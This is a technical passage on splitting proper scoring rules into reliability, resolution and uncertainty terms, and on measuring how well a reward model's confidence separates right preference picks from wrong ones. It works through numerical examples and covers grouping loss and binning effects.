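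Overconfidence accounts for a larger share of the log loss than of the Brier score. Reliability is a tenth of resolution under the Brier score but about a fifth under log loss. Log loss measures differences between probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly twice the squared difference near 0.5 but more than four times the squared difference when the stated probability is 0.9 and the frequency is 0.8.

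Every strictly proper scoring rule splits this way, as Bröcker (2018) proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, a result that first appeared in 2009. The argument takes only a few lines. Let e(o) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability o, and let d(f, o) be the extra expected penalty for stating f instead. By definition, the average score in a group is e(oₖ) + d(fₖ, oₖ). Now imagine a forecaster who always states ō. This forecaster's average score in the group is e(oₖ) + d(ō, oₖ). Over the whole test set it is simply e(ō), because the score of a constant forecast depends only on how often the event happens. Therefore

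Σ (nₖ/n) e(oₖ) = e(ō) − Σ (nₖ/n) d(ō, oₖ),

and averaging the group scores gives

score = Σ (nₖ/n) d(fₖ, oₖ) − Σ (nₖ/n) d(ō, oₖ) + e(ō).

If a scoring rule is proper, d is never negative. If the rule is strictly proper, d is zero only when the two probabilities are equal, so a reliability term of zero means the model is calibrated. The error rate is not strictly proper, so a badly overconfident model could have a reliability term of zero under it.

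Bröcker acknowledges that Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg derived a similar split for yes-or-no events in 1982. His contribution was to cover events with more than two outcomes, which would include preference data where raters can declare a tie. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, treat forecasts of an average, so their version would suit data in which raters grade how much better one response is than another. Prati and Johari (2026) show in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that the Brier split holds for each label when a classifier predicts several at once, such as separate judgements of helpfulness and honesty.

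Different scoring rules can rank models differently by resolution. Suppose one calibrated model has confidence 0.75 on every pair, and another has confidence 1 on a fifth of the pairs, all of which it gets right, and 0.5 on the rest. The first has higher resolution under the Brier score, 0.0625 against 0.05. The second has higher resolution under log loss, 0.139 against 0.131, because log loss gives more weight to certainty. Bröcker shows that the first model has at least as much resolution under every proper rule if someone who saw only its forecasts could imitate the second model's by adding randomness. In this example, neither model's forecasts can be used to imitate the other's in this way.

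### Sharpness depends only on the forecasts

Sharpness is the spread of the stated probabilities, so it can be measured without knowing the outcomes. For the Brier score, a natural measure is the variance of the stated probabilities, which can be compared directly with resolution, the variance of the observed frequencies. The three rain forecasters from earlier, in a town where it rains on 24% of days, show how sharpness and resolution differ.

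| Forecaster | Sharpness | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always announces 24% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Announces 80% or 10% after studying the sky | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.104 |
| Announces 80% or 10% at random | 0.078 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.261 |

The table assumes that it rains on exactly 24% of the days in each of the random forecaster's groups. The whole spread of that forecaster's predictions therefore counts as miscalibration and raises the score above that of the constant forecast, while the same spread counts as resolution for the forecaster who studies the sky and lowers the score by the same amount.

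When forecasts are calibrated, every stated probability equals the observed frequency in its group, so the variance of the forecasts equals the resolution. More generally, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proves that resolution is the variance of the forecasts after recalibration. In the 100-pair example, the stated probabilities have a variance of 0.085, which is 0.035 higher than the resolution of 0.05 because the forecasts are overconfident.

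"Sharpness" has other meanings in older work. Sanders used it for the average variance within groups, which depends on the outcomes and for which lower is better. Bröcker notes that some authors use it for the resolution term, so a claim that one model is sharper than another is hard to interpret without a definition.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) made sharpness prominent in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, where they wanted to rank forecasts of quantities such as wind speed. Each round of their simulation draws a number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, and then draws the outcome from a normal distribution centred on μ. The ideal forecaster knows μ and states the true distribution. Another ignores μ and always states the long-run distribution. Two more know μ but distort it. After 10,000 rounds, a standard calibration check looked essentially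 the same for all four, so it could not identify the ideal forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means keeping only the calibrated forecasters and choosing the one whose forecasts are most concentrated. They conjectured that this is equivalent to finding the ideal forecaster, but left open which kind of calibration is required.

Pohle reports that Alexander Tsyplakov proved a version of the conjecture in 2011, taking calibration to mean that outcomes match each stated forecast. For yes-or-no events, this means Murphy's reliability term is zero. The conjecture then holds for the Brier score because resolution equals sharpness. The score becomes outcome uncertainty minus sharpness, so the sharpest calibrated forecaster scores best.

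Real forecasts are almost never perfectly calibrated, which is a problem for the principle. Pohle illustrates this with a forecaster who observes μ with noise and uses the noisy reading as the forecast. Both μ and the remaining randomness in the outcome have a variance of 1, so always forecasting the long-run average gives a mean squared error of 2. If the noise has a variance of 0.5, the noisy forecaster has a resolution of 0.67 and a miscalibration of 0.17, for an error of 1.5. This is better than the constant forecast, yet a strict calibration requirement would exclude the noisy forecaster and keep the constant one. If the noise variance is 2, the noisy forecaster's error rises to 3 and the constant forecast is better, although recalibrating the noisy forecasts would reduce their error to 1.67.

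Pohle instead proposes replacing sharpness with resolution, and reducing miscalibration and increasing resolution together, without requiring either first. By the decomposition, this is the same as minimising the score. It seems the better guide for reward models, which are often overconfident after training. Tripling the reward scores of a calibrated model with confidence 0.75 raises its sharpness from 0.0625 to about 0.215 but leaves its resolution at 0.0625. A developer could easily mistake such a rise in average confidence during training for progress.

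Pohle concedes that sharpness has the practical advantage of being much easier to measure than resolution. Measuring a reward model's sharpness requires only unlabelled pairs, whereas measuring its resolution requires rater labels.

### The fixed baseline of preference data

The baseline Brier score for rain forecasts depends on the climate. Where it rains on 1 day in 100, a forecaster who always announces 1% scores 0.0099. That is far better than the 0.104 of the skilled forecaster in the rainier town, but mostly because of the difference in climate.

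This problem doesn't arise with preference pairs, because the first response wins half the time on a symmetrised test set. Outcome uncertainty is therefore always 0.25 for the Brier score and 0.693 for log loss. A Brier score above 0.25 means that the model's miscalibration is larger than its resolution.

A one-sided test set gives the same total score as the symmetrised set, but the split is useless. Every group has an observed frequency of 1, so outcome uncertainty and resolution are both zero and the entire score counts as reliability. For example, the calibrated model with confidence 0.75 on every pair has a Brier score of 0.1875. On the symmetrised set, this is an outcome uncertainty of 0.25 minus a resolution of 0.0625. On the one-sided set, all of it counts as reliability, so the model appears miscalibrated.

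The groups on a symmetrised set also come in mirrored pairs, such as 0.9 and 0.1, which contribute equally to resolution. Resolution is therefore the squared distance between accuracy and 0.5, averaged over levels of confidence. A model whose confidence never varies, like the 0.75 model, can still have substantial resolution. To test whether confidence separates right picks from wrong ones, we therefore need to split the score for a different event, "the pick is right".

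The highest achievable resolution differs between test sets, even when their baseline is the same. If a share π of raters prefers the first response, even a perfect forecast has an expected Brier score of π(1 − π). Two raters chosen at random disagree about that pair of responses with probability 2π(1 − π). The best achievable Brier score, averaged over a test set, is therefore half the rate at which raters disagree. If the agreeing raters come from the same pool as the labels, the agreement rates of 76% and 73% that Shen and colleagues cite would imply best possible scores of 0.12 and 0.135. Resolution could then be at most 0.13 and 0.115, about half of the maximum of 0.25.

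The agreement rate only gives a range for the best possible log loss. With 73% agreement, that loss is 0.441 if raters split about 84 to 16 on every pair, and 0.374 if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the others.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the part of a score that remains after recalibration, which was 0.200 in the 100-pair example, into two components. One comes from information in the inputs that the model discarded when it reduced them to one number. The other is variation that the inputs cannot explain, including differences between individual raters and chance. If raters agreed 76% of the time on those 100 pairs, no model could eliminate 0.12 of the remainder. A better reward model could still reduce the other 0.08 by using more of the information about the responses.

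A constant forecast of 0.5 is also very easy to beat. Siegert argues that the baseline should be the forecast people would use if the model were unavailable, and tested this on 27 years of European summer temperature forecasts. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees against the long-run distribution but 0.043 against a simple rule based on the previous year's temperature, so the simple rule could provide nearly half of the apparent skill. A comparable baseline for reward models might be "prefer the longer response". If that rule matched rater labels on 60% of the 100 pairs, stating 0.6 for the longer response would score 0.24, and the recalibrated model's lead over the baseline would shrink from 0.05 to 0.04.

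### Resolution without direction

Suppose a developer accidentally swaps the chosen and rejected responses in the training data, and the resulting reward model prefers the wrong response in every test pair with a confidence of 0.9. The first response in a pair then never wins when the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and always wins when the model gives it 0.1. The model's resolution is 0.25, the highest possible value. Its reliability and Brier score are both 0.9² = 0.81.

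The formula for resolution squares the difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so being wrong every time counts as much as being right every time. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, accepts this in its guide to checking forecasts, which defines resolution so that a forecast has it if it separates two kinds of outcome, even if it is wrong about which is which. A model that is always wrong still provides real information, because reversing every pick would make it perfectly accurate.

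However, ordinary recalibration such as temperature scaling would not recover that information, because it keeps the order of the scores. At best, it would shrink every probability for this model towards 0.5 and lower the Brier score to 0.25. Arnold and colleagues describe a version of the decomposition, due to Timo Dimitriadis and co-authors, with the same restriction that a higher stated probability may never map to a lower recalibrated one. Under that version, the reversed model has a miscalibration of 0.56 and a discrimination of zero, which is closer to how a developer would judge it.

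A partial reversal is harder to notice. If a reward model is right on only 30% of the pairs where its confidence is 0.95, perhaps because it overrates long answers, those pairs add as much to Murphy's resolution as they would if it were right on 70% of them. The accuracy in each group distinguishes the two cases.

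## Why a calibrated reward model may not recognise its own errors

The calibrated model with confidence 0.75 on every pair has a resolution of 0.0625, which comes entirely from its picks rather than its confidence. To measure what confidence contributes, we can apply Murphy's decomposition to the event that the pick is right, meaning that it matches the rater label.

### Resolution from accuracy and resolution from confidence

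Changing the event being predicted does not change the Brier score. A right pick with confidence c scores (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores c² for either event. Reliability also stays the same, because a confidence of 0.9 in picks that are right 80% of the time is off by 0.1 in both cases. Only the outcome uncertainty and resolution terms change.

Suppose the model has confidence cₖ on a share wₖ of the pairs and is right on a fraction aₖ of those. Its accuracy a is the weighted average of the aₖ. Outcome uncertainty is now a(1 − a), the Brier score of a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every pair. The resolution for the new event is the confidence resolution:

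confidence resolution = Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)².

On a symmetrised test set, resolution on preferences is the average squared distance between accuracy and 0.5, or Σ wₖ(aₖ − 0.5)². Writing aₖ − 0.5 as (aₖ − a) + (a − 0.5) and expanding the square gives

Σ wₖ(aₖ − 0.5)² = Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + 2(a − 0.5) Σ wₖ(aₖ − a) + (a − 0.5)².

The middle term is zero because the deviations of the aₖ from their own average cancel. Hence

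resolution on preferences = (a − 0.5)² + confidence resolution.

The squared term depends only on accuracy. Moving to the new event removes it from the resolution and also from outcome uncertainty, since 0.25 − (a − 0.5)² = a(1 − a), which is why the total score doesn't move. (If the model gives some pairs a confidence of exactly 0.5, the identity holds when each of those ties counts as half right.)

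In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the model was right on 80% of its confident picks and 60% of its hesitant ones, for an overall accuracy of 0.7. Its resolution of 0.05 splits into 0.04 from accuracy and 0.01 from confidence. Log loss splits in the same way, except that the accuracy term is ln 2 − H(a) instead of the squared term. This gives a resolution of 0.106, with 0.082 from accuracy and 0.024 from confidence. By either measure, most of the apparent discrimination between pairs came from overall accuracy.

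Confidence resolution also has an upper limit. A reward model picks whichever of the two responses it gives the higher probability of being preferred, so its confidence in a pick is never below 0.5, and it can't mark a pick as probably wrong. If the model is calibrated, each aₖ therefore lies between 0.5 and 1. For a given accuracy a, the aₖ vary most when the model is always right on some pairs and right half the time on the rest, which gives a confidence resolution of (a − 0.5)(1 − a). That is 0.06 at 70% accuracy and 0.04 at 90%.

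### Four models that are right on 70% of pairs

Two more measures help compare models. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for error detection is the chance that a randomly chosen right pick has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Selective accuracy is the accuracy after a developer sets aside the pairs with the lowest confidence.

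Consider four reward models, each right on 70% of pairs. Model A has a confidence of 0.70 on every pair. Model B has a confidence of 0.55 on half the pairs, where it is right 55% of the time, and 0.85 on the rest, where it is right 85% of the time. Models C and D divide the pairs into the same halves as B, but C has confidences of 0.65 and 0.95, and D has confidences of 0.65 and 0.99.

| Model | Stated confidence | Share right | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC for error detection | Accuracy on the more confident half |
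|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.611 | 0.50 | 70% |
| B | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.555 | 0.68 | 85% |
| C | 0.65 / 0.95 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.1975 | 0.601 | 0.68 | 85% |
| D | 0.65 / 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.2023 | 0.704 | 0.68 | 85% |

Over 200 pairs, B is right on 85 of its 100 confident picks and 55 of its 100 hesitant ones. That makes 140 right picks and 60 wrong ones, and 45 of the wrong picks are hesitant. B's AUROC is the probability that a random right pick has higher confidence than a random wrong one, plus half the probability that the two tie. The first probability is (85/140) × (45/60) = 0.455 and the second is 0.446, so the AUROC is 0.68. The same calculation applies to C and D, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. All of A's confidences tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

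ECE is zero for both A and B, although only B gives any sign of which picks are wrong. A developer who chose the model with the lowest ECE might also take A over C or D, which would avoid miscalibration that is easy to repair but lose the ability to find errors. Suppose the developer has 1,000 pairs and experts can check only 500 of them. A gives no sign of which to check, so the developer would have to choose 500 at random, and these would contain about 150 of the 300 errors. The 500 least confident picks of B, C or D would contain 225.

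D scores better than A under the Brier score but worse under log loss. Under the Brier score, D's confidence resolution of 0.0225 outweighs its reliability term of 0.0148. Under log loss, the confidence resolution is 0.055 and the reliability term is 0.149, mostly because 15% of the forecasts made at 0.99 confidence are wrong. D's log loss is worse than the 0.693 of a model that always forecasts 0.5. Yet D's forecasts are at least as informative as A's, since anyone who has them can reproduce A's by ignoring them and stating 0.70. Bröcker warns that when forecasts are unreliable, a proper score need not favour the more informative ones.

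Recalibration makes C and D match B. Replacing each stated confidence with the observed accuracy gives an exact match, and temperature scaling gives a close one. Dividing C's score differences by about 1.76 changes its confidences to 0.59 and 0.84, and dividing D's by about 2.66 changes them to 0.56 and 0.85. Recalibration cannot help A, because A's confidence is already right on average and does not distinguish between pairs.

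Two models can match on a proper score and all three of its terms but differ in how well their confidence separates right picks from wrong ones. The earlier model with a constant confidence of 0.75 has the same Brier score, ECE and resolution on preferences as B, and nearly the same log loss. But all of its resolution comes from accuracy, whereas B gets 0.04 from accuracy and 0.0225 from confidence. The constant model is better if a developer has to use every pick, because it is right on 75% of them, but B is better if the developer can drop the less confident half, because it is right on 85% of the rest.

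### What AUROC and selective accuracy measure

Confidence resolution squares the differences between groups, so it has the limitation described earlier and doesn't show whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If B assigned a confidence of 0.85 to the pairs it gets right 55% of the time and 0.55 to the others, its confidence resolution would still be 0.0225. Its AUROC would fall to 0.32, which would show that the confidences were reversed.

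Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers have long used Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when no confidences tie, and they call what it measures "resolution". Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, point out this link and illustrate what AUROC measures with two programs that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but gives 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong, so an investor who acts only on its 0.6 forecasts never loses. The second program has an AUROC of 1, but the first has a better log loss, Brier score and ECE.

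No sensible reward model could match that investor's program, which can identify a wrong prediction without identifying which of the other two outcomes is right. A reward model chooses between only two responses, so identifying a wrong pick would also identify the right one. If the pick is right at least half the time at every level of confidence, as calibration guarantees, the highest possible AUROC is (3a − 1)/(2a), where a is accuracy. This is 0.79 at 70% accuracy and 0.94 at 90%. B's 0.68 is therefore closer to the maximum than it would appear on a scale from 0.5 to 1, and comparing the AUROCs of two reward models is risky when their accuracies differ much.

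AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities are right. Prati and Johari treat ranking as a separate question from calibration and note that the area under the curve need not be a proper score. Developers need calibrated confidences if they act on a fixed threshold, such as accepting picks above 0.9, but not if they only want to check the most doubtful tenth of the pairs.

Selective accuracy is closer to how people use confidence, because it gives the error rate they will face. A model with higher overall accuracy can have much lower selective accuracy. Among the image classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM. But when the models could skip low-confidence images, EfficientNet-V2-XL never passed 95% accuracy on the rest, however many it skipped, while ViT-B/32-SAM did so whenever it could skip at least half.

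Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective accuracy with that of an ideal classifier that ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. If the ideal classifier were 70% accurate overall, it would be right on all of the 70% of cases where it was most confident. They attribute the shortfall of real classifiers to causes including noisy labels, models too simple for the task, and poor ranking of cases by confidence. This ideal is too strict for reward models, because a calibrated model with 70% accuracy can be certain of at most 40% of its picks. On the more confident half of the pairs, such a model can therefore reach at most 90% accuracy, and B reaches 85%.

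Published reward models do show some ability to separate right picks from wrong ones. After recalibration, *WildReward* had an ECE below 3% on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models. Its accuracy was 87% on the half of the pairs with the largest score differences. *CAMEL* (2026) describes a language model that reads both responses and names the better one. In place of a score difference, it measures confidence by the absolute log-ratio of the two verdicts' probabilities. Wrong verdicts were concentrated at low confidence, and accuracy rose steeply with confidence. That analysis used training examples, though, so the separation could be weaker on new pairs.

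Other AI systems are more like model A. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) plotted an AI's confidence separately for its right and wrong answers on several datasets, and on some of them the two distributions overlapped heavily. The paper suggests that better calibration methods would help people and AI work together. On datasets with heavy overlap, only methods that add new information about each case would help.

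### Pairs with equal confidence but different chances of error

B's confidence of 0.85 matches its average accuracy over half the test set. Suppose half of those pairs concern code, where B is right 97% of the time, and the other half concern medical advice, where it is right 73% of the time. The average is still 85%, so B is calibrated and nothing in the table would change. But B is underconfident about code and overconfident about medicine, and a developer who trusts all its 0.85 picks equally will accept nine times as many errors on medical questions as on code.

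Meelis Kull and Peter Flach named this hidden variation "grouping loss" in 2015. Let q be the true chance that a rater agrees with the model's pick on a particular pair. Under the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of q within each level of confidence, averaged over the levels. Under log loss, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces the variance. In B's 0.85 group, q is 0.12 above or below the group's average, so the variance is 0.0144.

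*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a cancer test. Of the people given a risk of 0.6, 60% have cancer, but they could be made up of two equal subgroups, one in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. A calibrated classifier can even have the best possible accuracy while giving almost everyone the wrong probability, as long as each probability falls on the correct side of the decision threshold.

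For a reward model, the outcome uncertainty of "the pick is right" now divides into three parts:

a(1 − a) = confidence resolution + grouping loss + average of q(1 − q).

A better model could reduce the grouping loss by using more of the information in the responses, but no model can reduce the last part, rater disagreement (half the rate at which two raters disagree). With a single label per pair, grouping loss and rater disagreement are indistinguishable. The table gives three situations in which model A would get identical scores on every measure described so far.

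| How raters see A's picks | Confidence resolution | Grouping loss | Rater disagreement | How often two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% favour the pick on every pair | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 58% |
| 55% favour it on half the pairs, 85% on the rest | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 62.5% |
| All favour it on 70% of pairs, none on the rest | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 100% |

In the top row, A is a perfect forecaster. All pairs are equally doubtful, and whether a pick counts as an error depends on which rater labelled the pair. In the middle row, A misses a difference that B detects. In the bottom row, the raters are unanimous, and A picks the wrong response on 30% of pairs with the same confidence as on the others. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore a defect in the model only if some pairs are more doubtful than others.

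A second independent label for each pair would tell the three situations apart, because it reveals how often raters agree. If they agree 76% of the time, as in the comparisons of summaries mentioned earlier, the disagreement term is 0.12. A model with 70% accuracy then has 0.09 left to divide between confidence resolution and grouping loss. B would have captured a quarter of it. Since confidence resolution can't exceed 0.06 at this accuracy, at least 0.03 of the 0.09 is out of reach unless the model also changes some of its picks. (All of this concerns what raters prefer. Mistakes that the raters share don't show up in q at all.)

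Most test sets have only one label per pair, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower bound on grouping loss from such data. They take cases with similar confidence and use a decision tree to split them into regions, based on the network's internal representation of each input. They measure how often the network is right in each region, on cases not used to build the tree. If accuracy differs between regions by more than chance would produce, the network has grouping loss. The method also subtracts the variation caused by lumping slightly different confidences into one bin. It misses any variation inside a region, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the grouping loss is small.

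They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other depictions of the same kinds of object, most of the networks had a substantial amount, and recalibration didn't remove it. After recalibration, the network ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated on these images overall, but strongly overconfident about some and underconfident about others. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on five topics that were new to it, but showed no sign of any on the five in its training data.

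If reward models behave like these networks, equal confidences are least comparable on prompts unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the approach to language models, where the event being predicted is that the model's answer is correct. It estimates the lower bound from differences in error rate between subgroups of answers with the same confidence.

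Rabanser and Papernot describe a related check that trains a second model to predict, from the first model's internal features, whether each of the first model's answers is right. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, that confidence leaves out available information. Developers could run this check on a reward model with ordinary preference labels, provided they hold some pairs back for the test. Better predictions would show that the grouping loss is real and partly recoverable, but if the second model does no better, the result would be harder to interpret, since that model might be too weak.

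### Calibration methods and error detection in image classifiers

The algebra shows that a model can be well calibrated and still be poor at detecting its own errors. Studies of image classifiers have measured how often this happens, and some found that methods for improving calibration make errors harder to detect.

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary training with methods known to reduce overconfidence, using several networks trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an ECE of 4.14% and an AUROC for error detection of 0.908. Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two pictures and their labels, lowered the ECE to 2.97% but also lowered the AUROC to 0.869. Label smoothing, which replaces the target probabilities of 0 and 1 with less extreme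 ones, lowered the AUROC to 0.819. Focal loss, which gives less weight to pictures the network already classifies easily, lowered the ECE to 1.60% and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.907.

These methods reduce confidence on all pictures, including the ones the network classifies correctly. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, argues that this erases information about how hard each picture is. It uses the same split into calibration and grouping loss, and concludes from the distribution of confidences that label smoothing improves calibration but worsens grouping loss.

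The harm was smaller on CIFAR-100, where mixup lowered the same network's AUROC only from 0.850 to 0.840. The harm also depends on the measure, because mixup made some networks more accurate. On CIFAR-100, three of the four networks had a lower error rate with mixup, averaged over every number of pictures a user might skip. A user who cares about errors on the pictures that aren't skipped could reasonably prefer mixup for those networks, even where the AUROC is slightly worse.

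Softened labels are also a remedy for overconfident reward models, so the result for label smoothing is relevant here. With two responses, moving a fixed share of each label to the other response changes the best forecast in the same way as the random label flips discussed earlier. As long as that share is below one half, a higher true probability still gives a higher forecast, so with unlimited data the order of the confidences would stay the same. Any loss of AUROC would have to come from how a network learns from limited data. Developers who soften their labels can check for such a loss by comparing the AUROC with and without softening.

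Studies disagree on whether temperature scaling helps a network recognise its own errors. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues fitted the temperature on held-out pictures, the AUROC fell slightly for all three networks on both datasets, in one case from 0.908 to 0.892. Fitting it on the test pictures themselves raised the AUROC by at most 0.0024. Galil and colleagues, however, found that temperature scaling improved the AUROC of most of the 523 ImageNet-trained classifiers they examined. In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) replied to the earlier Zhu study, arguing that suitable calibration can help. They fitted a separate temperature for each category, depending on whether the network was over- or underconfident about it. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, only their method and ordinary temperature scaling beat the uncalibrated network as they passed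 more of the doubtful pictures to experts. Label smoothing started with the highest accuracy but fell behind once they removed 5% of the pictures.

Rabanser and Papernot explain that temperature scaling can affect error detection because, with more than two categories, it can change which of two pictures has the higher confidence. Suppose a classifier gives one picture probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two categories, and gives another picture 0.55 for one category and 0.05 for each of nine others. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The top probability rises from 0.6 to 0.69 for the first picture and from 0.55 to 0.93 for the second, so the second now has the higher confidence. Whether such swaps help depends on the network. Galil and colleagues found that models that benefited tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, while those with temperatures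 above 1 tended to get worse. Overconfident networks need temperatures above 1, which may be why the Zhu studies saw small losses.

This dispute doesn't apply to reward models. With two responses, confidence is the logistic function of the absolute score difference divided by the temperature, so a larger difference always means higher confidence, and temperature scaling can't change AUROC or selective accuracy. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) makes the same point about visual question-answering models with a logistic output. Temperature scaling left their accuracy and selective-prediction scores unchanged but reversed which of two training methods had the lower ECE, so the original ECE comparison depended on a scale that one fitted number could correct. Category-by-category temperature scaling has no direct equivalent for reward models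 either, because "first" and "second" are not real categories. A developer could instead fit separate temperatures for different kinds of prompt, which would reorder the pairs and could recover some of the grouping loss between code and medical advice in the earlier example.

Some recalibration methods can worsen how confidence ranks cases, even with two responses. Histogram binning replaces all the confidences in a range with a single value, which creates ties and discards the model's ordering within that range. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for this reason. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly changed how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most, because the average can reorder cases in ways that no adjustment of a single network's confidence can.

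Across the 523 ImageNet classifiers, lower ECE went moderately with higher AUROC (rank correlation −0.44), but the relationship varied between families of similar networks. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets, so the better-calibrated ones also tended to be better at flagging their errors. It reversed to +0.76 among 28 networks of a design called XCiT, so a developer who chose the XCiT with the lowest ECE would probably have picked one of the worst at flagging its errors.

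## Estimating the terms from a finite test set

Models A to D each produce only one or two distinct confidences, so counting their correct picks at each level is easy. On a test set of 3,000 pairs, a real reward model may produce 3,000 different confidences, each with a single outcome. If every distinct value forms its own group, accuracy in each group is either 0 or 1. Reliability then equals the Brier score, and confidence resolution equals the outcome uncertainty, however good the model is. Arnold and colleagues call such a decomposition degenerate and useless in practice. Pooling pairs with similar confidences avoids this, but the results then depend on the choice of bins.

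### Choosing the bins

Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of confidence, such as 0.50 to 0.55, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of pairs. Equal-width bins have the same boundaries for every model, but some may hold only a few pairs, whose observed accuracy is mostly noise. Equal-count bins avoid that, but their boundaries differ between models.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) compared equal-width and equal-count bins on simulated data with a known calibration error, using confidences that resembled those of real image classifiers. Equal-count bins gave more accurate estimates. The choice of estimator also affected which of three recalibration methods looked best for each of ten classifiers. The usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins agreed with their best estimate of the truth for three classifiers. A version with equal-count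 bins, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next, agreed for seven.

Wide bins can hide errors, because overconfidence at one end of a bin cancels underconfidence at the other. Narrow bins hold few pairs, so their estimates are noisy. The best number of bins therefore grows with the test set. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) puts the best growth rate for equal-count bins at the cube root of the number of cases, so eight times as many pairs justify twice as many bins. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the bias of ECE and the number of bins that minimises those bounds.

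On small test sets, even a tiny change in the number of bins can matter. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted observed frequency against stated probability for 92 rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different plots with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins.

### Two extra terms

Once a bin contains different forecasts, Murphy's three terms may not add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing:

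Brier score = reliability − resolution + outcome uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance.

The within-bin variance is the average variance of the stated probabilities inside a bin. The within-bin covariance is twice the average covariance between stated probability and outcome inside a bin.

Suppose a reward model is right on 30 of the 50 pairs where its confidence is 0.6, and on 40 of the 50 pairs where its confidence is 0.8. Its Brier score is 0.20. If all 100 pairs go in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7. Reliability and confidence resolution are then zero, and outcome uncertainty is 0.21. The within-bin variance term adds 0.01 and the within-bin covariance term subtracts 0.02, which brings the total back to 0.20.

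Stephenson and colleagues measured the effect on 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than usual. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the sum of the three ordinary terms exceeded it by as much as 25%. They recommend adding the two extra terms to resolution, because one-to-one recalibration cannot easily remove them. The resulting "generalised resolution" depended much less on the number of bins. For a reward model, the correction is usually tiny with ten or more bins. For example, if the model is calibrated and its bins are 0.04 wide, the three ordinary terms overstate the Brier score by about 0.0001.

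### How chance inflates the terms

Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated and its confidences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, so it is right on about 70% of pairs. A developer tests it on 3,000 pairs, split into ten bins of 300. In a bin with a true accuracy of 0.7, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/300), or about 0.026. The average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. Averaged over the ten bins, this gives an ECE of 0.020, even though the true ECE is zero. On most test sets of this size, the ECE would fall between 0.01 and 0.03.

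Binned reliability squares the deviations. Its average is therefore the variance of the observed accuracy, which is about 0.2/300, or 0.0007.

The next table keeps the accuracies the same but raises every stated confidence by 0.02 or 0.10.

| True gap in every bin | Average measured ECE | Excess due to chance | Average binned reliability | Excess due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
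| 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0107 | 0.0007 |

When the true gap is large, chance makes some measured gaps bigger and others smaller, and these errors cancel. When the true gap is near zero, they can't cancel, because the absolute value turns every deviation into a positive error. Roelofs and colleagues also found in simulations that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. A developer can subtract the excess in reliability because it stays constant, but the excess in ECE depends on the unknown true gap.

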